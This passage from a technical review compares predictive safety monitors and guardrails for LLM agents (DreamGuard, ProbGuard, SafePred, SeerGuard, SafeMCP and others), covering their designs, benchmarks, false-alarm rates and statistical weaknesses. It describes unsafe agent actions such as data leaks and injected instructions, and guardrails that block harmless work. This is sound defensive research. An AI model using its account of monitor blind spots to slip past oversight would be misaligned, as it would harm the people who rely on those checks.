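where v is always 1 for a run that has already reached a violation, and v₀ is 0 for every other run. From "mild", the probability of a violation within one step is 13%. Within two steps, the run can reach a violation immediately (0.13), stay at "mild" and then reach one (0.74 × 0.13), or move to "elevated" and then reach one (0.13 × 0.07). These add up to about 24%. Repeating the calculation gives 32% within three steps and 45% within five. Dhodapkar and Pishori's own five-step figure is 46.3%, because they didn't round the chances first.

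The same calculation gives a run at "critical" only about a 30% chance of a violation within five steps. This seems backwards because the chain mixes different kinds of task. Many of the runs at "mild" were communication tasks, such as writing to clients, and every communication run ended in a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fitted a separate chain to each kind of task. In communication tasks, a run at "mild" has an 85.1% chance of a violation within five steps. The chance is 56% to 67% in data-handling tasks and below 5% in system administration and debugging, whatever the level. Their monitor looks up the probability for the current task and level, and intervenes if it exceeds a threshold.

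Dhodapkar and Pishori also calculate that every agent will eventually cause a violation if it runs unsupervised forever, because every level in the chain has some route to "violated" and no route leads back out of it. This result has little relevance to real agents, which usually finish a task and stop.

### How much of the prediction is the task

Dhodapkar and Pishori tested the monitor on 72 other runs. It flagged 94.7% of the 38 runs with a violation and 11.8% of the 34 safe runs. In the runs with a violation, the flag came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. Claude Haiku, which judged each step without the history, flagged 52.6% of the runs with a violation and 38.2% of the safe ones.

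The kind of task alone could explain the monitor's result. Of the 186 runs with a violation in the whole collection, 180 were communication or data-handling tasks. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the same proportions in the test set, so it should contain 36 violations and four safe runs from these two kinds of task. Flagging those 40 runs and no others would catch 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and stop 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%), which matches the monitor's rates without following the run.

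The violation labels depend mainly on which tools the agent used and which files it read, so an email sent after the agent has read sensitive data counts as a violation even if the agent removed the sensitive parts. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks. Some of the violations that the monitor predicts could therefore be harmless emails.

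### ProbGuard: the probability of staying safe

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; originally named *Pro2Guard*) also uses a Markov chain, but an expert defines its states for each application. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each state records whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time has run out.

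ProbGuard uses recorded runs to estimate the probability of moving from one state to another. It gives a small probability to transitions that are possible but never occurred in those runs, so that a short record doesn't make an accident look impossible. At each step, it calculates the probability that the run will stay safe. In the kitchen example this probability is 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt that names the rule and the risky transition. The agent can then turn off the stove before it leaves.

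How early ProbGuard warns of a violation depends heavily on the threshold. In a test with Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use an LLM, a threshold of 0.3 caused no false alarms, and the average warning came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation, depending on the scenario. At 0.7, the longest average warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard also flagged every safe run, so a warning did not indicate that a violation was coming.

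Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard live on simulated household tasks, with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. Without ProbGuard, 40.63% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.38% of its tasks. With a threshold of 0.9 and an immediate stop at each alarm, only 2.60% of runs were unsafe, but the agent completed only 10.42% of its tasks. When ProbGuard warned the agent instead of stopping it, 14.07% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.74% of its tasks. As with TS-Guard, the agent got much more done when it was allowed to continue, but with ProbGuard more runs were also unsafe.

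ProbGuard has a mathematical bound on the error in its probabilities, but the bound didn't apply to these tests because Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs, and even their less demanding version of the bound requires at least 185. The bound also assumes that the states capture everything that matters. If the expert forgot to include whether a child is in the kitchen, more runs would not correct the omission.

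### DreamGuard's forecast

DreamGuard, the guardrail from Lin and colleagues, learns its own description of a run, so nobody has to choose the states. It first uses an existing language model, Qwen3-4B, to convert the task instruction, the latest observation and the proposed action into separate lists of 2,560 numbers, called embeddings. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings.

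A recurrent network then keeps a summary of the run and updates it at every step. The summary has a fixed size, so DreamGuard doesn't have to process the whole history again. One part, hₜ, carries information forward from earlier steps, and another, zₜ, adds information from the latest observation. When the agent proposes an action aₜ, DreamGuard calculates the next state:

hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, zₜ, aₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ ~ p(ẑₜ₊₁ | hₜ₊₁)

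ŝₜ₊₁ = (hₜ₊₁, ẑₜ₊₁)

The action hasn't run yet, so DreamGuard draws a likely value for its result, ẑₜ₊₁, from a learned probability distribution p. The combined state ŝₜ₊₁ is DreamGuard's forecast, a list of numbers that a person can't interpret. SafePred, another guardrail with a world model, instead has an LLM describe the consequences in words.

Two small networks, called heads, score the forecast together with the action and the task instruction. The immediate-hazard head estimates whether the action would cause harm as soon as it ran. The prefix-risk head estimates whether the run so far is leading towards a hazard. The world model predicts only one step ahead, so any longer-range prediction has to come from how Lin and colleagues trained the prefix-risk head.

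### Two stages of training

In the first stage, the network learns from recorded runs to predict the embedding of the next observation. Training also penalises differences between the state the network predicts before an observation and the state it computes afterwards. This stage doesn't require anyone to label actions as dangerous. The network learns what usually follows an action, including many details irrelevant to safety.

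The second stage uses risk labels. The immediate-hazard head learns to give 1 to hazardous steps and 0 to the others. The prefix-risk head also has a target of 1 at the hazard, but its target for a step d steps before the first hazard is

y = exp(−(d − 1)/1.5), for d = 1, 2 or 3

This gives 1 for the step just before the hazard, 0.51 for two steps before and 0.26 for three steps before. Earlier steps and all steps in safe runs get 0. This stage is meant to make the world model risk-aware. It keeps the core of the recurrent network fixed but changes other parts of the world model along with the heads.

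### From scores to a verdict

A single high prefix-risk score may be noise, so DreamGuard also uses two averages of the scores so far. One is an exponential average, in which older scores gradually lose weight. The other is the plain average of the last few scores. DreamGuard combines both with the immediate-hazard score by a rule called noisy-or:

S = 1 − (1 − w₁·p_hazard)(1 − w₂·p_exponential)(1 − w₃·p_recent)

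Each w is a weight. The fused score S is high if any of the three inputs is high, and can also be high if several are moderate. DreamGuard blocks the action if the immediate-hazard score alone reaches the block threshold. Otherwise, it holds the action if S reaches the hold threshold and passes it if not.

The table uses invented scores for the agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and creates a public link. The weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The exponential average gives equal weight to the new score and the previous average, and the recent average covers three steps. The block threshold is 0.9 and the hold threshold is 0.6.

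| Proposed action | Immediate hazard | Prefix risk | Exponential average | Recent average | Fused score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the file | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 | PASS |
| Move it to the shared folder | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | PASS |
| Create a public link | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.84 | HOLD |

For the link, the fused score is 1 − (0.30 × 0.71 × 0.75), or 0.84. If the immediate-hazard score had been 0.95, DreamGuard would have blocked the link. With a hold threshold of 0.3, it would have intervened one step earlier, when the agent moved the file.

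### Conformal thresholds

Lin and colleagues set both thresholds with split-conformal calibration, which uses safe runs set aside from training. For the hold threshold, they take the highest fused score in each of n safe runs and sort these maximums from lowest to highest. The threshold is the k-th value, where

k = min(⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, n)

and α is the share of safe runs in which they are willing to accept a false alarm. With 19 safe runs and α = 0.1, k is 18. The highest score in a new safe run is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions among the 19 old ones, and only the top two positions trigger a hold. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 10%, however good or bad the scores are. They calibrate the block threshold in the same way, but on the immediate-hazard scores and with a smaller allowance for false alarms.

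This guarantee covers only false alarms, since calibration uses no unsafe runs. It also requires the new runs to come from the same source as the calibration runs. DreamGuard's thresholds come from SafetyDrift, so the guarantee doesn't extend to its false-alarm rate on other benchmarks. A company that calibrated a guardrail on office tasks and then used it for database work would also lose the guarantee.

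### Accuracy on four benchmarks

Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, then used the same thresholds on three other benchmarks. The counts in the table are numbers of runs. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | DreamGuard's F1 | Highest F1 of another guardrail |
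|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 96.4 | 87.1 |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 74.9 | 80.0 |
| ASB | 74.2% | 13.6% | 82.1 | 70.4 |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 82.9 | 79.1 |

DreamGuard's training runs came from neither ASB nor ASSE-Security, so its results on them are good evidence that what it learned transfers. Its results on AgentDojo are less favourable. AgentDoG 1.5 flagged nearly the same share of unsafe runs as DreamGuard (76.6%) with a lower false-alarm rate (19.6%), and its F1 was 80.0. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 78.3 and flagged 6.3% of the safe runs, though it caught fewer of the unsafe ones. With the same thresholds, DreamGuard's false-alarm rate was about eight times as high on AgentDojo as on SafetyDrift.

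The SafetyDrift result is the main evidence that DreamGuard can predict long-horizon risk, but it seems to come from very few runs. Lin and colleagues don't give the size of the test set, but all the detection and false-alarm rates they report for it are multiples of 1/27, which suggests 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. If DreamGuard caught 26 of 27 unsafe runs, its true detection rate could plausibly be between about 82% and 99%.

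Some of the published figures also seem to come from a different set of runs. GuardAgent intervened before the hazard in 87.1% of unsafe SafetyDrift runs, which fits 27 of 31 but no whole number out of 27. The figures for four other guardrails also fit 31 runs, while DreamGuard's fits 27. GuardAgent's published F1 is 74.0, but its detection and false-alarm rates would give 69.6 with 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. The appendix mentions a check for duplicate runs before the final split, so some results may predate it. The appendix also reports that DreamGuard's detection rate varied by only ±0.2 percentage points across three repetitions, but one changed verdict in 27 runs would move the rate by 3.7 points.

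DreamGuard may also benefit from the link between task type and outcome in SafetyDrift. Across the whole collection, a rule that flags every communication and data-handling run would catch 96.8% of the violations and wrongly flag 11.7% of the safe runs. DreamGuard receives the task instruction, so it could learn much of this rule without tracking the agent's actions. Its false-alarm rate is lower than the rule's, but among 27 safe runs the difference is only about two runs.

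### Early interventions

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of the unsafe runs, by an average of 3.63 steps. The training labels mark a hazard as approaching only in the three steps before it, so at least some of the interventions must have come at steps that the labels would count as free of risk. This would make sense if DreamGuard partly recognises the kind of task.

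In the one SafetyDrift run that Lin and colleagues describe in detail, the risk score rises suddenly rather than building up. An agent has to replace a software package that has a known vulnerability. The fused score reaches 0.341 when the agent opens the vulnerability report, then falls to 0.007 by the seventh step. At the eighth step the agent requests the home page of PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The score jumps to 0.921, and DreamGuard holds the request. SafetyDrift labels this same step as the hazard, so DreamGuard did not intervene early. It is also doubtful that the step was hazardous, because the agent had just queried the same index from the command line, which SafetyDrift labels as harmless.

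Early intervention was much less common on ASSE-Security, at 34.8% of unsafe runs. Most of its hazards are immediate, so there are often no earlier warning signs to detect. The result also depends on which step annotators label as the first hazardous one. Two people reviewed each run in this benchmark and chose the same step 79.6% of the time. Moving the label one step later can turn an intervention at the hazard into an early one.

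### What each part of DreamGuard contributes

Lin and colleagues removed parts of DreamGuard and repeated the ASSE-Security test:

| Version | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Unsafe runs flagged before the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DreamGuard | 77.2% | 9.8% | 34.8% |
| No recurrent summary of the run | 100% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Scores the current state, not the predicted one | 76.1% | 25.4% | 43.2% |
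| No immediate-hazard score | 37.5% | 7.1% | 13.0% |
| No prefix-risk score | 83.4% | 24.9% | 25.8% |
| No averaging over time | 70.1% | 10.9% | 34.2% |
| No first training stage | 100% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| No second training stage | 64.1% | 2.4% | 9.8% |

The version that scores the current state is the closest test of whether prediction helps. It caught almost as many unsafe runs as the full system but flagged more than twice as many safe ones. Predicting the next state therefore seems to have reduced false alarms. It didn't lead to earlier interventions, which were more common without it.

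The same calibration procedure sets every version's threshold on SafetyDrift. A high false-alarm rate on ASSE-Security can therefore mean that a version's scores don't separate safe runs from unsafe ones, or only that its threshold transfers badly. Comparing the versions at the same false-alarm rate would distinguish between these explanations. Repeating the experiment on SafetyDrift would also be useful, because ASSE-Security contains few of the long-horizon risks for which Lin and colleagues designed the prefix-risk score.

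### The online test

In the live test, an agent based on GPT-5.1 worked on the 100 cases from ASSE-Security with simulated tools. With DreamGuard, the safety rate was 72.92% (35 of the 48 unsafe cases), and the agent completed 90.38% of the harmless tasks (47 of 52). Without a guardrail, it completed 49 harmless tasks, only two more than with DreamGuard.

TS-Guard came second, with 32 safe outcomes and the same 47 completed tasks. Lin and colleagues report that DreamGuard's advantage is statistically significant (p < 0.05), but a difference of three cases is too small to support this. Even if the two guardrails had differed only in those three cases, an exact two-sided test would give p = 0.25. Lin and colleagues ran the experiment three times and may have counted the same cases repeatedly. The results suggest that both guardrails helped considerably, but don't show which is better.

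For this test, Lin and colleagues set α to 0.6, which allows false alarms in up to 60% of safe runs like those used for calibration. The agent still completed most of the harmless tasks, so α was a poor predictor of how much the guardrail would disrupt its work.

### TRACES: learning from whole-run labels

DreamGuard's second training stage needs a label for each step, and the disagreements about ASSE-Security show how hard such labels can be to assign. *TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a guardrail with only one label per run, safe or unsafe. A separate language model processes the run, and at each step TRACES compares the numbers computed inside that model with a set of learned patterns, such as one that might correspond to repeated failed searches. A recurrent network then tracks how the matches change and estimates the probability that the run will end up unsafe.

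Training pushes this probability down at every step of a safe run. In an unsafe run, it pushes the probability up, weakly at first and more strongly towards the end. It also adds a penalty if an earlier step in an unsafe run gets a higher probability than a later one. A rising probability on an unsafe run is therefore partly a product of the training method. TRACES predicts only how the run will end, not the next state as DreamGuard does.

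On ATBench, the version of TRACES based on Qwen3-4B judged 83.0% of complete runs correctly. Li and colleagues also measured how well risk scores separate unsafe runs from safe ones while the runs are still in progress, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. TRACES scored 82.2, and the best other guardrail scored 62.9. This measure gives stronger evidence of foresight than a count of early alarms, because a guardrail does poorly on it if it also rates safe runs as risky.

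TRACES did worse when Lin and colleagues trained it on SafetyDrift and tested it on ASSE-Security. It flagged 72.8% of the unsafe runs and 36.1% of the safe ones. Li and colleagues had reported up to 97.6% accuracy on the same benchmark, but the two teams prepared the data differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Lin and colleagues' test is still relevant because a company that buys such a guardrail would probably also use it on tasks unlike its training data.

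### Why an early alarm need not show foresight

Suppose a guardrail raises an alarm at random in 10% of steps. Its alarms carry no information about later hazards, but if a run has its first hazard at step 8, the chance of an alarm in the seven steps before it is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. The guardrail would therefore seem to predict about half of such hazards. It would also flag about 57% of safe eight-step runs.

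Similarly, in Li and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B without special training labeled every complete run in ATBench unsafe. It also raised an alarm before the end in 53.7% of the unsafe runs, compared with 47.5% for TRACES, but its score for separating safe runs from unsafe ones was exactly 50. Another weakness of the early-alarm count is that it includes any alarm before the run ends, even if the harm has already happened.

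DreamGuard's results follow the same pattern. Without the first training stage, it flagged 63.0% of unsafe runs before the hazard, up from 34.8%, but it also flagged 92.0% of safe runs. Comparisons of early detection are therefore useful only between guardrails with similar false-alarm rates. A good test would also include a baseline that reads only the task instruction, and pairs of runs that begin the same way but end differently.

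Such pairs matter because an agent can come close to harm and then avoid it. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) presents a detector called TACIT and applies it to runs cut off at successive points. In one case, a user asks for their latest note about a budget, and the retrieved note contains an instruction. The paper concludes that the difficulty is "stopping an agent that was about to do the right thing". An alarm raised when the agent reads such a note may come early enough to prevent harm, but it also interrupts an agent that would have ignored the instruction.

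### JANUS: training prediction and judgment together

In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) train a guardrail, VANGUARD, to predict the details that help it judge an action. VANGUARD is a single language model with eight billion parameters. It first writes a short summary of what the agent will probably do next. It then reads the run so far and that summary, and labels the run safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Only the unsafe label blocks the agent.

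Xiong and colleagues trained VANGUARD on 75,180 partial runs from simulations. GPT-5.5 labelled each one and summarised what happened next. In training, VANGUARD writes eight summaries for each partial run and makes eight judgments from each summary. A summary earns the reward

r = (1 − λ) · similarity + λ · usefulness

where similarity measures how well the summary matches what really happened, usefulness is the average score of the judgments based on it, and λ is 0.5. Suppose a correct judgment scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.1 for having the right format. One summary says that the agent will email a customer file to an outside address. Its similarity is 0.6, and six of the eight judgments are correct, so its usefulness is 0.775 and its reward is 0.69. Another summary says only that the agent will send an email. Even with a similarity of 0.8, it earns 0.56 if just two judgments are correct.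 Training therefore favours the summary with the safety-relevant detail.

Xiong and colleagues tested VANGUARD live, with agents based on Qwen3-32B in four simulated benchmarks. The table gives the share of cases in which an attack succeeded or the agent behaved unsafely:

| Benchmark | No guardrail | Best of six other defences | VANGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 16.6% | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 29.3% | 10.2% | 6.8% |
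| AgentLAB | 28.8% | 12.3% | 8.8% |
| LPS-Bench | 84.2% | 32.3% | 7.5% |

VANGUARD's gain is largest on LPS-Bench, which tests planning over many steps. But Xiong and colleagues measured its effect on harmless tasks only in AgentDojo, where agents completed 68.0% of 97 tasks both with VANGUARD and without a guardrail. A guardrail can prevent most failures on LPS-Bench by stopping nearly every plan, so VANGUARD may have stopped many harmless plans there, and the published results don't rule this out.

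The experiments on AgentDojo, AgentLAB and LPS-Bench suggest that prediction helps. When Xiong and colleagues left the prediction task out of training, the average failure rate on the three benchmarks rose from 7.2% to 14.9%, and agents completed only 52.6% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks. When they trained VANGUARD normally but removed its summaries during the test, the failure rate was 12.3%. The second comparison is less informative, because VANGUARD was trained to judge with a summary and might have done worse without one even if the summary contained nothing useful. Xiong and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

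Replacing VANGUARD's predictions with summaries of what really happened next lowered the average failure rate only slightly, to 5.2%. The predictions may have been nearly as useful as those summaries, or VANGUARD's judgments may have depended mostly on the run so far.

Another experiment let VANGUARD read only the beginning of each run. When it read the first quarter, 49.8% of LPS-Bench cases ended in failure, compared with 33.2% for Qwen3Guard. When it read the first half, its failure rate fell to 27.9%, the lowest of the four guardrails in this experiment. The early steps evidently contained some warning of later harm, but most of VANGUARD's advantage on LPS-Bench came from evidence later in the run.

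## Tests with live agents: predicted consequences and recoverability as gates

Guardrails tested with live agents differ in how they respond to a risk. SafePred sends the agent advice and lets it try again. SeerGuard ends the run, SafeMCP hides tools that the agent could misuse, and POLAR refuses calls when it finds no acceptable way to undo them. ReGuard replaces the agent's action with a safer one. The tests all took place in simulated or isolated environments.

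### SafePred: forecasts in words

Language models are trained on a great deal of data about websites and software, so they can often predict what a click will do without special training. WebDreamer (2024) used this ability to help web agents choose better actions. A language model describes how the page would change after each possible action, and an LLM scores the descriptions. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) credits WebDreamer with showing that such simulations can improve an agent's decisions on the web. WebDreamer was meant to help agents complete more tasks, not to prevent harm.

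Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEPRED*, identify three weaknesses of this approach as a safety check. Its forecasts may omit details that matter for safety. Forecasts over many steps are unreliable because the page can change or an attacker can intervene at any point. Finally, an agent that never learns why an action is risky may propose it again.

SafePred is a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its ordinary windows and menus. Like ShieldAgent, it first has an LLM turn safety documents into a list of rules. Chen and colleagues add a general rule that every action must help with the user's task. At step t, a second use of an LLM, as the world model, receives

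xₜ = (sₜ, aₜ, I, 𝒫, 𝒯, Pₜ)

where sₜ is a text description of the current screen, aₜ is the proposed action, I is the user's task, 𝒫 is the list of policies, 𝒯 is up to seven recent steps, and Pₜ is the agent's current plan.

The world model produces a short-term forecast of how the screen will change and a long-term forecast of how the action will affect the rest of the task, such as whether it creates an obstacle or can't be undone. SafePred doesn't simulate the steps in between, so the long-term forecast is a judgment about one action rather than a series of predicted states.

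The world model then lists any policies that the predicted outcome would violate, and SafePred converts the violations into a risk score. If the score is at most 0.7, the action runs. Otherwise, SafePred adds an explanation and a suggested alternative to the agent's prompt. The agent then revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a fixed number of attempts.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the need for this with an agent that has to set up a Python project. The instructions don't mention a virtual environment, which is a separate Python installation for a single project, so the agent tries to change the system's Python version. In the short term, the project runs, but package managers and other services depend on the old version, and repairing them could require reinstalling the system. A useful long-term forecast would include those dependencies and could lead to advice to create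 a virtual environment. Chen and colleagues publish no forecast or score for this case, so it isn't evidence that SafePred achieves this aim. A fixed rule against changing the system's Python would also work, provided someone had written it beforehand.

They do publish forecasts for other cases. In one, an agent has to run a script that requires an administrator's password. SafePred predicts that the agent will type the word "password" at the prompt and gives the action a score of 0.8. After receiving SafePred's advice, the agent waits for the user to enter the real password. In another case, SafePred gives the same score to an agent that has clicked "Edit bookmark" several times without making progress. Repeating the click breaks the rule that actions must help with the task, even though it isn't dangerous. SafePred therefore corrects ordinary mistakes as well as unsafe actions, which helps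 explain its effect on task completion.

### SafePred's results

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, using Qwen3-Max as the world model and an agent based on GPT-4o. In OS-Harm, the agent works in desktop applications. Some tasks contain hostile instructions, and in others the danger comes from the agent's own mistakes. WASP puts hostile instructions on web pages.

Policy compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent follows the safety policies, as judged by an LLM. It is not a detection rate, because an agent that does nothing usually complies. Task completion is the share of tasks the agent finishes, judged by an LLM in OS-Harm and by fixed rules in WASP.

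| Guardrail | OS-Harm: complied | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: complied | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Policies in the prompt | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

HarmonyGuard is the most informative comparison. It is a reactive guardrail that also sends corrections to the agent. Like SafePred, it ran on Qwen3-Max, so the choice of model can't explain SafePred's advantage. On WASP, SafePred's lead is much larger in completed tasks (21.4 percentage points) than in compliance (4.7 points). Chen and colleagues class all of WASP's attacks as short-term risks, so this result provides little evidence about whether SafePred can foresee delayed harm.

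The test of long-term risks used 44 OS-Harm tasks, such as those in which a mistake would be hard to notice later or would make human review harder. The agent complied in 93.2% of these tasks without a guardrail, and in 100% with either the general safety prompt or SafePred. Since a short prompt is enough for a perfect score, this test can't show that prediction makes an agent safer. However, the agent completed only 2.3% of the tasks with the prompt, compared with a published figure of 35.0% for SafePred.

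That figure is probably a mistake. No whole number of tasks out of 44 gives 35.0%, which is also SafePred's completion rate for OS-Harm as a whole. The other published figures imply that the agent completed 35 of all 100 tasks and 24 of the 56 short-term ones, which leaves 11 of the 44 long-term tasks, or 25.0%. That is far more than the one it completed with the safety prompt, but only one more than the ten it completed without a guardrail. On these tasks, SafePred seems to have made the agent slightly safer without reducing the number it completed, but the evidence that it made the agent more productive is weak.

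Removing parts of SafePred made similarly small differences on the long-term tasks. Without the long-term forecast, the agent complied in about 93% of the tasks and completed 22.7%. Without the advice about the current action, it complied in all of them but completed 15.9%. The forecast may help with compliance and the advice with completion, but each difference comes from three or four tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested the role of prediction more directly by corrupting the forecasts.

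### Why live and recorded results can differ

Chen and colleagues also had each guardrail label individual steps from recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred labelled 90.6% of the steps correctly, compared with 89.5% for HarmonyGuard and 89.4% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI model that classifies text according to a given policy. The OpenAI model had a lower false-alarm rate than SafePred (2.5% against 4.5%). Since SafePred was only slightly more accurate than the reactive guardrails, its much larger lead in live task completion must come mostly from how the agent used the advice.

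This helps to explain why SafePred did poorly as a baseline in Lin and colleagues' tests of DreamGuard. Those tests use recorded runs and leave out the part of SafePred that seems to help most. They also penalise unnecessary interventions more heavily. If SafePred objects to a pointless but harmless click, the whole run counts as flagged, whereas in a live test the agent would lose only one attempt.

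SafePred also depends on its policies, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it judges risks less accurately when the policies are vague. They extracted each benchmark's policies from the paper that introduced the benchmark, so SafePred had a good description of the harms it would face. It would probably do worse on a benchmark whose harms its policies don't cover, or on tool calls that have no screen to describe.

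To make SafePred cheaper to run, Chen and colleagues trained a smaller model, SafePred-8B, to imitate larger ones. They collected 1,575 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, and trained Qwen3-8B on 1,417 of them. With SafePred-8B as the world model, the agent complied in 94% of OS-Harm tasks and completed 23%. Compliance was clearly higher than with no guardrail, but the agent completed only one more task. The training answers also came from OS-Harm, so the test doesn't show how the small model would handle unfamiliar tasks.

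### SeerGuard: refusing risky taps on a phone

SeerGuard, the guardrail from Yu and colleagues, checks agents that operate a phone. Before the run begins, it reads the user's instruction and rejects obviously harmful requests. One of the developers' examples is "Factory reset my phone", though a phone's owner could have a good reason to ask for this. During the run, SeerGuard receives a screenshot and the proposed action, describes the likely next screen in words, and labels the action safe or unsafe, giving a reason. It ends the run if it labels the action unsafe.

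Both checks use the same model, which Yu and colleagues trained from Qwen3-VL-8B on about 148,000 examples. Recordings of dangerous phone use are rare, so they also had an LLM invent ten safe and ten unsafe actions for each of 100 popular apps. In one of the unsafe examples, the user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt on Amazon, and the agent clicks the checkout button. This is labelled an unauthorised purchase, although the user asked for the T-shirt. A model trained on such examples is likely to stop some actions users want.

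Yu and colleagues tested SeerGuard on MobileSafetyBench, which has 150 high-risk tasks that an agent should refuse and 100 low-risk tasks that it should complete. The researchers combine the results into weighted scores, and the completion rates below are calculated from those scores.

| Agent | High-risk tasks completed, no guardrail | With SeerGuard | Low-risk tasks completed, no guardrail | With SeerGuard |
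|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% | 13% | 92% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 16% | 93% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% | 13% | 42% | 34% |

SeerGuard prevented roughly two thirds of the unwanted completions, but it also stopped the two stronger agents from completing about a quarter of their low-risk tasks. This loss is less visible in the weighted scores because most of them give safety more weight. Letting the agent try again after a refusal, as SafePred and TS-Guard do, might have saved some of these tasks.

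The check on each action accounts for nearly all of the protection. The Qwen agent completed 13% of the high-risk tasks with this check alone, the same share as with the full system, and 38% with only the instruction check. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that the danger was visible in the instruction for just 14 of the 150 high-risk tasks.

Two of the Qwen agent's results give a rough idea of how much chance affects the test. The agent completed 22% of the low-risk tasks with the action check alone and 34% with both checks. Adding another reason to refuse can't help an agent finish a task, so this 12-point difference probably reflects variation between runs. The same agent's drop from 42% to 34% could easily be chance too, but the losses for GPT-5.1 and Gemini are too large to attribute to chance.

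Yu and colleagues also tested the model's forecasts separately. It correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 70.2% for the same model before training and 83.2% for people. MobileWorld, another model trained from Qwen3-VL-8B to predict screens but not to judge safety, answered 71.4% correctly. On MobileRisk, which contains 204 recorded runs, MobileWorld detected only 51.0% of the unsafe runs, while the untrained model detected 63.7%. So slightly better prediction didn't lead to better risk detection. SeerGuard's model detected 79.4%, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about 40% of the safe runs.

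### SafeMCP: removing tools before the agent chooses

SafeMCP can prevent a bad choice without refusing any action, because it controls the list of tools the agent receives. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gains access to an administrator's account, which comes with many new tools, including one that turns off the firewall. Using that tool to keep its connection open would expose the whole system. If SafeMCP leaves the tool off the list, the agent can instead open only the network ports it needs.

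Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of state. In a safe state, no available action leads to a serious failure. In a critical state, nothing has gone wrong yet, but at least one available action could lead to failure. An unsafe state is one in which failure has occurred or has become unavoidable. Ideally, SafeMCP would offer the agent only the tools in

Φ*(s) = {a : P(next state is unsafe | s, a) = 0}

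where s is the current state and a is a tool call. Wang and colleagues prove that a best choice exists for an agent restricted to this set. The proof assumes that the set is known, so it doesn't show that a trained model will find it.

SafeMCP runs on the MCP server. When the agent requests a tool call, SafeMCP predicts the resulting state, labels it safe, critical or unsafe, and lists the tools that would be dangerous in that state. If the label is unsafe, SafeMCP blocks the call and returns an error. Otherwise, the call runs, and SafeMCP omits the dangerous tools the next time the agent requests the list of available tools.

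This works best when each tool does one thing. A tool that turns off a firewall is easy to hide, but hiding a general database tool stops the agent from reading records as well as deleting them. SafeMCP also cannot prevent actions that don't pass through its server, such as the web request that deleted PocketOS's database.

Wang and colleagues trained the model in three stages. It first learned to predict the next state and any later unsafe steps, then learned from 2,000 worked examples how to reason about them. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct labels and for lists close to the right set of tools. If lists were simply scored right or wrong, one missing tool would count as a complete failure, and the model could learn to hide too much.

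SafeMCP was tested on ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates the tools and the danger comes from unclear requests or the agent's misunderstandings. RL-Guard, an earlier system, has the agent criticise its own action and choose again. In the table, 1 is the best possible score.

| Agent | No guardrail: safety / utility | RL-Guard: safety / utility | SafeMCP: safety / utility |
|---|---|---|---|
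| GPT-4o | 0.42 / 0.25 | 0.89 / 0.09 | 0.99 / 0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 / 0.17 | 0.88 / 0.09 | 0.98 / 0.15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 / 0.54 | 0.94 / 0.39 | 0.94 / 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 / 0.07 | 0.77 / 0.03 | 0.85 / 0.07 |

SafeMCP greatly improved safety for every agent. It reduced utility only slightly for the three weaker agents, whose utility was already low without a guardrail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed far more work than they did without a guardrail, and SafeMCP reduced that amount by about a fifth. Claude's results with SafeMCP were only slightly better than with RL-Guard. All four agents are well behind current models, so Claude's result is the best guide to how much utility a capable agent might lose.

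On AgentHarm, which mixes harmful and harmless requests, SafeMCP wrongly blocked about 1% of the harmless ones when the agent was GPT-4o. Removing the first training stage, which teaches the model to predict states, raised the harmful-request score from 0.19 to 0.26, where lower is better. Removing the reinforcement learning raised it to 0.36. Learning to predict states seems to help, but less than the reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to use its predictions.

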